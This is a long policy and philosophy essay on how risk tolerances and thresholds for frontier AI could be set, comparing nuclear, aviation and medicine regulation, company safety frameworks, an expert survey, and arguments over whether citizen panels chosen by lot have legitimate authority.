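With both nuclear power and frontier AI, people must weigh large, fairly certain benefits against a small chance of disaster, and rely on specialists to estimate that chance. The Korean panel shows that several hundred ordinary people can make this kind of choice in an orderly way, and that nearly all of them will say they accept the result. Its task was easier in one respect, because engineers have decades of experience with reactors, including several accidents, and can test pumps and valves to see how often they fail. This evidence gives nuclear regulators a basis for numerical limits, although Fukushima showed that estimates based on it can leave out something important.

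NICE usually has even better evidence, because researchers can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and researchers' estimates of their likelihood vary enormously. A panel could set a clear risk tolerance, accepting a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and rejecting a one in 20 chance, and still not know what to recommend because it wouldn't know how likely a catastrophe was.

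Experience in South Australia and Japan suggests that many members would then choose caution, especially if most of the evidence came from the companies that wanted permission. This could be a sensible response to an estimate that nobody can check, though some people would call it an irrational fear of technology. Not every panel would necessarily be cautious. Members of the Korean panel learned more about nuclear power and moved towards finishing the reactors, although they were considering a familiar technology and a project already under way.

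Mistakes about frontier AI could also be harder to correct. NICE can withdraw its support for a drug, and an operator can shut down a reactor, although the waste remains. But a developer can't recall a model once people around the world have copied it.

Nuclear accidents can spread radiation across borders, but no panel described here gave seats to people from neighbouring countries. The foreign governments that objected to Japan's phase-out could press their interests in ways that ordinary people abroad could not. South Australia did propose giving the Aboriginal community nearest the waste a veto, as well as holding a statewide vote, because a majority might otherwise impose the danger on a few. With AI there might be no such local community, since a catastrophe could endanger people on the other side of the world as much as those living next to the data centre.

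## What would it take to set a risk tolerance for frontier AI, and who sets it now?

Somebody would have to state how much risk is acceptable, experts would have to estimate how much risk each model adds, and an authority would have to stop the models that exceed the limit. At the end of 2026, AI companies mostly decide which dangers are too great. European and American laws require them to write down their policies but let them choose most of the limits.

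### From a tolerance to a decision

A risk tolerance can guide decisions only once somebody turns it into a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. Nobody can check whether a company respects a tolerance like "we accept very little risk of mass death", but a regulator could check a threshold like "at most a one in 5,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people".

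The threshold has to specify which harms count, over what period and where. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period would fit a company's business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American nuclear regulators count the people within 50 miles of a plant, while a threshold for AI might have to cover the whole world. Terrorists could attack without AI, so the threshold should normally refer to the risk that a model adds. That increase should be an absolute figure, because a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths.

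The direct way to use a risk threshold is to estimate a model's risk before release and compare the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries work like this, but estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on an indirect method. Experts first build a risk model, which maps the steps from a capability to a harm. They use it to set a capability threshold, the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. Testers then check whether a new model has reached that level. If it has, the company must add safeguards or stop.

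In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a capability threshold too lax or too strict. It can be too strict, for example, when the people who would misuse a dangerous capability can't get access to the model, because the capability then does little damage.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A company collects the profit from releasing a model but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong, so it has a reason to tolerate more risk than the public would. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to inform decisions but not dictate them.

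The evidence on some dangers has improved since 2024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a 2025 spying campaign. Analysts can therefore base estimates of AI-assisted hacking partly on real attacks. Jackson and colleagues propose combining such evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links factors by probabilities and updates its estimate with new information. For phishing, the factors might include how convincing AI-written emails are and how often filters catch them. Estimates for AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties still depend mainly on expert judgment.

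### An invented example

Suppose a lay panel accepts at most a one in 5,000 added chance each year of a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. Experts think that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that a new model would raise each group's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The added risk is about

10 × 0.0001 = 0.001

or one in 1,000 a year. This is five times the panel's limit, so the model fails.

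If the model's true effect is ten times smaller, the added risk is one in 10,000, well within the limit. The number of groups matters just as much. With the original effect, the model would just meet the limit if only two groups tried. The panel's values are the same in every case, so its limit can't determine whether the model passes until experts have estimated the risk.

The same numbers also yield a capability threshold. The limit of one in 5,000 is a probability of 0.0002, so with ten groups the model may raise each group's chance by no more than 0.00002, or 0.002 percentage points. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't let people attempt real attacks. One method that Koessler and colleagues mention is to split the process into stages, such as having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it, and have a different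 assessor estimate the model's effect on each.

Suppose a group has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each of these five stages. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.032 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes if the model makes every stage a little easier.

| Chance at each stage with the model | Overall chance | Added yearly risk from ten groups | Verdict |
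|---|---|---|---|
| 20.25% | 0.034% | about 1 in 5,000 | At the limit |
| 21% | 0.041% | about 1 in 1,100 | Fails |
| 25% | 0.098% | about 1 in 150 | Fails |
| 50% | 3.1% | more than 1 in 4 | Fails |

To detect a rise from 20 to 20.25 per cent reliably, researchers would need a trial with roughly 400,000 volunteers in each of two groups, one with the model and one without. They therefore could not check by experiment whether a model close to a limit as strict as the panel's was over it. The limit would still rule out a model that helped attackers a great deal, because testers would notice if it raised the chance of success at each stage to 50 per cent.

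The panel would also have to say whether its limit applied to each model or to all models together. If ten companies each released a model that just met the limit, and the effects added up, the total added risk would be about one in 500 a year. American regulators dealt with a simpler version of this problem for rocket launches. They first set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (flying debris, toxic releases and blast), and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

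### Why facts and values don't separate cleanly

It is hard to divide the work so that experts only estimate the risk and the panel only sets the limit. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

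Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be *k* times as bad as holding back a safe one, and that *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it is the better choice only if

p × k < 1 − p, which means p < 1 / (k + 1)

If *k* is 9, the company should be more than 90 per cent sure that the model is safe, and if *k* is 999, more than 99.9 per cent sure. Testing can change *p* but cannot determine what *k* should be.

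Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. She examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes a study more likely to exaggerate the danger, while leaving them out makes it more likely to miss a real one. AI testers similarly have to decide whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen count as dangerous help if they contain one serious mistake, and how many days to spend trying to get round a model's safeguards before reporting that the safeguards work.

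Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, had objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. This is good advice, because an expert who tells a panel there is a 10 per cent chance of harm leaves it more choice than one who says "safe". But the way borderline cases are classified affects the probability too, and the expert still has to decide when an estimate is reliable enough to report.

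A probability can also leave the decision open. In the invented example, suppose the experts see a 90 per cent chance that the model adds a risk of one in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it adds one in 1,000. The average is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019

or about one in 5,300, so the model narrowly passes. If the panel wanted to be 95 per cent sure that the risk was below its limit, the model would fail, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is five times too high. If the panel had named only the limit, the experts would have to choose between these two readings of it, and their choice would decide whether the company could release the model.

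A panel should therefore decide more than a number. It could say how sure it wants to be, which kind of mistake it considers worse, and what should happen when the experts can't agree. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for harms that are more severe or harder to reverse, and lay people can discuss that principle without knowing biology. Experts could give ranges, say which judgments most affected their estimates, and show how the results would change under other assumptions. The Danish panel on environmental economics needed this kind of help to see that the discount rate was partly a question of values.

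The panel would probably need to meet at least twice, since few people can tell what a limit of one in 5,000 means until they have seen which models it would allow. It still could not review the hundreds of small decisions that go into a safety test. It could give general instructions, such as treating borderline answers as dangerous, but the developer's staff would still have a commercial reason to classify fewer answers as borderline. Independent testers would reduce this problem, and any disagreements with the developer's staff would show the panel where to ask questions.

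### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

Regulators in older industries have dealt with similar problems for decades. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare nuclear power, aviation, medicines and food. In all four, governments commonly define what is acceptable, companies have to show that they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking that they do.

| Industry | Form of the limit | Example | Main evidence |
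|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yearly probability, often with a duty to reduce risk further | US: damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation | Safety analyses and inspections |
| Aviation | Probability per hour of flight | US: a critical system failure less than once in a billion hours | Design analyses, technical tests and monitoring in service |
| Medicines | Benefits must outweigh risks | Denmark: a benefit–risk ratio that can change after a drug goes on sale | Clinical trials and reports of side effects |

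British nuclear regulators set two limits on a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. This rule avoids treating a risk just under a single limit as fine and one just over it as forbidden, though critics call the rule vague.

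Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mainly set risk limits in three ways. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, a few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and most appear to have copied another industry or country. Many have settled on a one in a million yearly chance of death for an individual, but they agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable yearly probabilities range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a risk can be acceptable even if it is a thousand times larger than one that is unacceptable under a Swiss agency's limits for tunnels and fixed installations. Anyone who wanted to copy an existing limit for AI would therefore have to choose which one.

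Some countries deliberately make their limits much stricter for bigger disasters. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills 10 × *N* people a yearly probability of

0.00001 / N²

For ten deaths, *N* is 1 and the limit is one in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, *N* is 100 and the limit is one in a billion. A hundredfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability ten-thousandfold, so the rule treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. For a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive, the limit would be about one in 60 billion trillion. No analysis could show that a company had met that limit, so a risk threshold for human extinction would need some other basis.

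Medicines are a poor comparison for extreme AI risks because the patient who takes the risk usually also gets the benefit, and can refuse the drug. Somebody who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the AI model. An AI model is more like a nuclear reactor, which can harm people who don't use its electricity. But medicines regulators have useful experience of weighing benefits case by case, and frontier AI could have very large benefits. Maritime regulators tried to use companies' revenue as a general measure of benefits, but for AI this would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that other people could use for free.

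The public has occasionally had a say in these limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's safety goals of 1983 as an example of public consultation. The lay panels on nuclear power in South Korea and Japan decided whether to build or keep reactors, not how safe each one had to be. Regulation has often come late. The United States passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed. Behrens and Özcan argue that governments shouldn't wait for a disaster before they set limits for AI.

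### Who sets the limits for AI

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris, according to Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly a year after that summit, Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

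Companies have largely filled the gap with their own safety frameworks. Three companies had published capability thresholds when Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, covers twelve companies' frameworks. Some describe fairly specifically the harms the company wants to prevent. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Neither company states what probability of such a disaster it would accept.

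Several companies also judge risk relative to what their competitors do. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI evaluated allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already released an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. Google DeepMind introduced a similar provision in 2025. This reasoning is sensible for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It gave detailed reasons, but outsiders can now rely less on one company to stop when the others continue.

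Governments have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal obligations. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

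These laws make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly, but they leave it much freedom in what to promise. This can reward vagueness, because a developer that writes "we will pause" at a certain threshold could be fined for carrying on, while one that writes "we may consider pausing" probably could not. Many frameworks already use such language, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and OpenAI's leadership has the final say on which remaining risks to accept.

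Many governments would need more expertise to enforce limits they set themselves. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well organised but weaker at evaluating models and checking that companies comply. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, which provide some of the best evidence for estimating risk.

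AI companies could also agree among themselves on limits to how capable their models may become, which each company could pass only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so a lower number means a better model.

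An agreement would make it harder for companies to use one another as an excuse, since the same limit would apply to all of them. But a limit on perplexity is a kind of capability threshold, so somebody would still have to decide how dangerous each level is and which safeguards are adequate. Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable, since further training can make a model far better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Even with a better measure, the companies would be choosing the limits among themselves.

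### Have the companies asked the public?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, about how much risk is acceptable. Eleven of the twelve scored zero on it.

| Company | Describes the harms it won't accept | Gives a probability for them | Consults the public or regulators on risk tolerance |
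|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Google DeepMind received its 10 per cent for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public. OpenAI, Magic and Meta each received 10 per cent for probability without stating one. OpenAI and Magic got credit for putting rough numbers on severe harm, and Meta for hoping that researchers would learn to quantify risks and benefits.

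The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company could have consulted the public without mentioning it there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public how their models should behave, and could ask a similar group about acceptable risk. SaferAI also sets a high standard, taken from industries with decades of practice, and it helped to write G42's framework. Its evaluation covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been replaced. None of this affects the main finding much, because a framework needed only a brief reference to public input to score above zero.

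### Who do experts think should decide?

Few experts want to leave the decision to the companies. For the University of Oxford white paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people in autumn 2024; 166 took part, and about 127 of those answered the question about who should set thresholds.

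| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents gave the lowest rating of all 98 statements to companies deciding alone. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could affect the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44). They also rejected decisions by governments alone, though much less firmly. Koessler and colleagues' preference for regulators is compatible with these results if a regulator makes the final decision after hearing from others. The ratings are the respondents' own, but Jonas Schuett co-wrote both papers, so the survey is not a fully independent check on the earlier argument.

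The experts rated input from the general public at 0.66, the lowest of six sources, compared with 1.43 for universities and research institutes and 1.04 for the people most affected by the risks. Some commented that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection applies more to asking people to estimate a risk than to asking how much risk they would tolerate. The respondents were also specialists themselves, so they were likely to favour input from specialists.

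Respondents had no clear favourite method for choosing the level of a risk threshold. Expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) all got mild support. They were neutral about relying on the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving (−0.02). That result is little evidence about public deliberation, since drivers may never have thought about how much danger is acceptable, and they choose only for themselves and those around them. Respondents were also neutral (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release, mainly because they didn't trust current methods of estimating risk.

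The stakeholder panels that the experts preferred differ from mini-publics because many members would have an employer's or organisation's position to defend. The panels would include governments, AI companies, academics, civil society groups and people affected by the technology. Consulting such groups can still widen the discussion. Raman and colleagues first concentrated on the malicious use of dangerous capabilities, then added harms such as large-scale discrimination after workshops with outside specialists. But a retired engineer or a school caretaker who belongs to no campaign or trade body would be unlikely to get a seat on a stakeholder panel. The survey did not ask about panels chosen by lot, so it can't show whether the experts would trust one with this decision.

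## Would a panel chosen by lot have the right to decide for everyone?

Even if experts trusted a panel chosen by lot to make a decision about risk, the panel might have no right to make it. Some philosophers want such panels to pass binding laws, because a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve and the members owe nothing to campaign donors. Critics object that everyone else would have to obey people they did not choose and cannot remove. The critics have the better case if nobody can overturn the panel's decisions, but their objection is much weaker if the panel advises the public or if parliament or the voters can overrule it.

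### Three meanings of legitimacy

People who call a decision legitimate may mean that the body had a right to make it, that it followed a fair procedure, or that the public accepts it. If a country picked a dictator by a fair lottery, few people would think the winner had a right to rule. A popular general who seized power might have public acceptance without a right to rule or a fair procedure. The South Korean panel's near-unanimous promise to respect the result was good evidence of acceptance among its members, but it could not show that 471 people were entitled to decide for some 50 million others.

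The philosopher Cristina Lafont is the best-known critic of giving panels binding power. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that only arguments can establish whether people should regard a panel as legitimate, since surveys measure only whether they do. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a government that cannot persuade people to comply has to force them or give up.

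### The case for binding panels

In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that choosing representatives by lot is more equal than electing them. Elections favour people with confidence, connections and the means to run for office. A lottery gives a shy cleaner the same chance of being chosen as a barrister. Her system rests on five principles, which The Nation's *Can “Lottocracy” Save Democracy From Itself?* lists as participation rights, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency.

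Every adult would have an equal but very small chance of serving. If a country with 50 million adults had 20 assemblies, and each drew 100 new members a year, they would fill 120,000 seats over 60 years. An adult would then have roughly a one in 400 chance of ever serving. Everyone else would have no direct part in making the laws.

Landemore also argues that varied groups make better decisions. She draws on the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a random group of capable problem-solvers can do better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The best performers often think alike and get stuck at the same point, but somebody in a mixed group may see a way forward.

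This result requires the members to agree on what makes one solution better than another. Engineers looking for a fault in a cooling system do agree on this, but people deciding how much danger to accept for cheaper electricity may not. When a panel has to choose a risk tolerance, the argument therefore has the same problem as Condorcet's jury theorem. Diversity would still help a panel prepare for the decision. For example, a nurse who works nights might notice that an emergency plan depends on staff who go home at six.

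Alexander Guerrero, another philosopher, starts from the failings of elections. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero, 2021) describes voters as rationally ignorant, meaning that most have little reason to study modern policy because it is extremely complicated and one vote hardly ever changes a result. Politicians who followed ignorant voters closely would make bad decisions, but Guerrero thinks it more likely that this ignorance protects politicians from scrutiny and so makes them easy for powerful interests to capture. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026) describes his alternative as 20 legislatures chosen by lot, each responsible for a single issue, which would give members time to learn their subject properly.

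A lottery would not prevent every kind of capture. A company can promise a well-paid job to a panel member as easily as to a member of parliament. Guerrero proposes safeguards against this, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that elected legislatures could adopt the same ones. A lottery's advantage must therefore come from removing the kinds of capture that elections create, such as dependence on campaign donors.

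That is an advantage, but companies that lost influence over legislators would have a strong reason to seek it over organisers and witnesses. Nobody on the Belgian panel on AI was running for office, yet a Microsoft employee sat on its oversight committee. Panels would need much better protection against such influence than most have had before anyone could confidently call them harder to capture than a parliament.

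### Does everyone outside have to defer blindly?

Lafont's main objection, in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, is that a binding panel demands "blind deference" from everyone outside it. Lafont uses the term for obeying someone without any reason to expect their decisions to match the ones you would make yourself if you had the relevant information and had thought about the matter. A voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense.

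Lafont calls deference blind when people obey a body only because it is likely to be right, since a correct decision might still conflict with their values. Deference need not be blind just because a person knows little about the subject. A bus driver who understands nothing about pension law, for example, can follow her union's advice because she has reason to think the union shares her aims.

Defenders of panels reply that members are ordinary people, so their conclusions show what the rest of the public would think after the same preparation. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that this reply wrongly assumes a panel can be both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves on the public's opinions. A random sample mirrors the public when it first meets, but the more its members learn and change their minds, the less they resemble the people they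 stand for.

Lafont asks defenders of these panels whether a panel's power is justified by the quality of its decisions or by its resemblance to the public. If they choose quality, they need to explain why specialists would not decide better, or why the organisers should not exclude biased citizens and add well-informed foreigners. If they choose resemblance, the panel loses its justification when it disagrees with the public.

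Pénigaud de Mourgues, whose review *The Oasis and the Mirage* draws on his observation of two French assemblies, doubts that a panel's claim to represent the range of views in society conflicts with its claim to pick out the best of them, since elected parliaments also claim to do both. This is a good reply, because a panel can be a fair guide to what people would think after several weekends of study even if it doesn't match what they think today.

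If a large majority of a random panel favours a rule, a citizen outside the panel has some reason to expect that she would agree. Lafont holds that unless the panel is unanimous, she has no more reason to believe that the majority shares her values than that the minority does, but this is too strong. Suppose a properly random panel ends up 70 to 30 in favour of a rule. About 70 per cent of the public would probably have favoured it after the same deliberation, so someone who doesn't know how her values compare with other people's has about a 70 per cent chance of being in that group. If the panel splits 52 to 48, she has almost no more reason to expect to agree with the majority than with the minority.

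Lafont nearly concedes this. She discusses a citizen who accepts a 1969 mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person their way as often as possible. She agrees that this citizen would not be deferring blindly to the majority.

But most people know something about how they differ from others. A farmer living beside a proposed waste site has no reason to assume that the average citizen's 70 per cent chance applies to her. Real panels are also small and made up of volunteers, which makes their percentages less reliable. Lafont's objection is therefore not a good general argument against trusting a panel's majority, but it holds when the vote is close and for people who have reason to think they are unlike the majority. A panel could help those people by publishing its reasons and showing which kinds of members voted each way.

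Lafont also worries that if panels keep making laws the wider public has never debated, people may, over many years, come to see those laws as alien. She illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country's lenient sentencing policy works well, but then an offender who was spared prison commits a terrible crime and a politician demands harsher punishment. Pettit would protect the policy by giving control of sentencing to a commission that included representatives of the public.

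Lafont replies that the public would stay as easy to inflame as before. European politicians cannot easily bring back the death penalty, because most Europeans have come to oppose it. She is probably right about policies that need support for decades. But persuading a whole country can also take decades, and some decisions about dangerous technology cannot wait that long.

In *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become*, Talbott suggests introducing lottery-based lawmaking step by step and stopping at a mixture of lotteries and elections. He thinks this would largely answer the worries about blind deference and alienation. The mixture helps because voters could notice when a panel had gone wrong and elect people to correct it. But such a panel would not have the final say, so Talbott is defending a more modest institution than the one Lafont attacks.

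### Authorisation and accountability

Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati extended the criticism in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, they argue that supporters of lotteries confuse an equal chance of ruling with equal power. Elections let all citizens exercise power together by choosing between competing programmes, and the result limits what representatives can do until the next election. A lottery gives a few people the power to impose their decisions on everyone else, and nobody has asked them to pursue any particular programme.

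A single voter has almost no power either, but voters can gain influence by organising. Someone who cares deeply about reactor safety can join a party, canvass her street and help to change a government. No amount of effort will improve her chances of being chosen by lot. Petit and Oleart raise a related concern about the EU's panels, which they say push aside parties, unions and campaign groups in favour of an almost mythical "everyday citizen".

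Supporters could ask the whole electorate to authorise a panel in advance, through a law or a referendum. Lafont answers that consent is not enough, and compares such voters to people who hand all decisions to a dictator they may later dismiss. The comparison fits a system in which panels make every law, but it is much weaker when voters ask one panel to answer one question within fixed limits and keep control of everything else. Lafont herself defends the power of constitutional courts, whose judges ordinary citizens cannot remove, because she thinks courts help minorities reopen public debate.

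She would also accept some decision-making by panels, such as choosing which of the public's proposals go to parliament. According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, she and Urbinati end up endorsing a system in which citizens propose measures, a panel selects and amends them, and voters decide whether to ratify the result.

Accountability is harder to secure. A member of parliament who approves a dangerous project may lose her seat, but a panel member never faces re-election. Pénigaud de Mourgues replies that panel members have to justify themselves to one another, and that an assembly with no other claim to authority would need to explain its decisions to win public consent. Members probably do feel pressure from one another. But an assembly would need public consent only if somebody could refuse to carry out its decisions, and nobody could if it had final legal authority.

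But elections give politicians only a weak incentive to prevent rare disasters. A government that accepts a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year has about a 99.6 per cent chance (0.999⁴) of completing a four-year term without one. Voters will notice the burden of precautions long before the benefit. The loss of electoral accountability is therefore a weaker objection to a panel on catastrophic risk than to one on schools or taxes, where voters can see results within a few years.

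### Choosing aims and advising voters

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed that citizens should choose society's aims, including how to trade one aim against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. A citizen can decide that clean rivers matter more than cheap paint without knowing chemistry, and a chemist has no special authority to overrule her.

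On Christiano's view, risk tolerance is mostly a choice of aims, so it belongs to all citizens as equals. A lay panel that made the choice alone would take it away from the rest of the public. His view fits better with a panel that clarifies the options before an election, a referendum or a vote in parliament. His argument also depends on separating aims from means, which is difficult when a tester's decision about a borderline result can determine whether a model meets the limit.

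In 2012, Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defended a different role for mini-publics, as trusted advisers to people who lack the time or interest to study every question. Someone facing a referendum on an unfamiliar subject could follow a panel's recommendation, much as she might follow the advice of a well-informed friend. She would not have to obey, and people with firm opinions could ignore the panel.

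Lafont objects even to voters following a panel's recommendation. She imagines a proposal that would have won 65 per cent of the vote but gets 80 per cent because uninterested voters copy the panel. Its opponents would then face what looks like overwhelming public support, although many of the supporters never considered the arguments.

This is a real drawback, but people already copy the opinions of parties, newspapers and relatives, and a panel has at least heard both sides. The problem is smaller if voters use a panel's advice carefully. Lafont agrees that they should look more closely when a panel contradicts their own opinion or is almost evenly divided. She prefers panels that help people think for themselves by setting out the main facts and the best reasons on each side. A minority could also use a panel's verdict to challenge popular opinion by showing that a representative group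 came to share the minority's view after hearing the evidence.

An advisory role is therefore the least open to the main objections. It keeps the benefit of a well-informed group and leaves everyone else free to disagree. Its weakness is that people with power can disregard the advice, and governments have often ignored advice they did not like.

### Should the most competent people decide?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subjected to important decisions made incompetently or carelessly. A defendant could fairly complain if jurors had ignored or misunderstood the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate. He would consider epistocracy, in which people who know more have more political power, for instance through extra votes for those who pass a test of political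 knowledge.

The usual reply, from the philosopher David Estlund, is that being right does not by itself give someone authority over others. A doctor may know what you should eat without having the authority to control what you eat. Citizens also disagree about who counts as competent, and a government that wrote the competence test could use it to weaken its opponents.

Brennan's argument is less convincing when the question is how much risk to bear. It would be reasonable to give toxicologists more say in estimating how dangerous a chemical is, but not to give their willingness to take risks more weight than a bricklayer's.

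A knowledge test could even distort the decision about how much risk to accept. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz found in a 1994 American survey that white men rated many hazards as less dangerous than women and non-white people did, and that the least worried white men were richer and better educated than average. If men like these did better on the test, an epistocracy would probably accept more danger than the public would, even though no one had argued that it should.

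Brennan could fairly reply that choosing a risk tolerance takes skill too. Someone who treats all very small risks as the same will choose badly even by her own values. This is a good reason to teach people before they decide, but not to exclude them. One form of epistocracy that Brennan discusses is the philosopher Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery", in which a random group of citizens gains the right to vote only after a period of study. This lottery differs from a mini-public mainly in that the rest of the public would have no vote at all, so the objections about authorisation apply to it in full.

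### People who had no vote

The arguments so far concern citizens of one country. A country of 80 million people has about 1 per cent of the world's population. If its panel accepted even a small chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, about 99 per cent of the people put at risk would be foreigners, who would have had no vote and no chance of being selected for the panel.

Philosophers disagree about whether people outside a country should have a say in its decisions. Under the "all affected" principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects has a claim to take part in it. Under the narrower "all subjected" principle, which Lafont sees no need to replace, only people who have to obey the decision do. Someone in Peru does not have to obey a Belgian law on AI, but she can still have a right not to be put in danger, whether or not she has a right to vote in Belgium.

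That right cannot amount to a veto over every risk, or nobody could drive a car. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more workable standard, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they also benefit from the deliveries and ambulances that driving makes possible. A person in Peru who shares the danger of a technology but gets none of its medicines or income has a strong complaint, however fairly Belgium chose its panel. She would have the same complaint against an elected parliament, so this is no reason to prefer elections to lotteries, but it does limit what any national body can settle alone.

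Minorities inside a country can vote but may be outvoted every time. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and would suffer half of the expected harm. On a proportional panel of 100 it gets ten seats, and the other 90 members can accept the risk over its objections. Lafont argues that a majority cannot legitimately settle questions of basic rights simply by outvoting people, and that the losers must be able to challenge the decision. A court could hear that challenge, or the law could give the group a veto, as South Australia proposed for the Aboriginal community nearest the nuclear waste. A panel might still serve such a group better than parliament does, because members hear the group's reasons before voting and, as Lafont notes, mini-publics usually include marginalised people more fully than other political institutions do.

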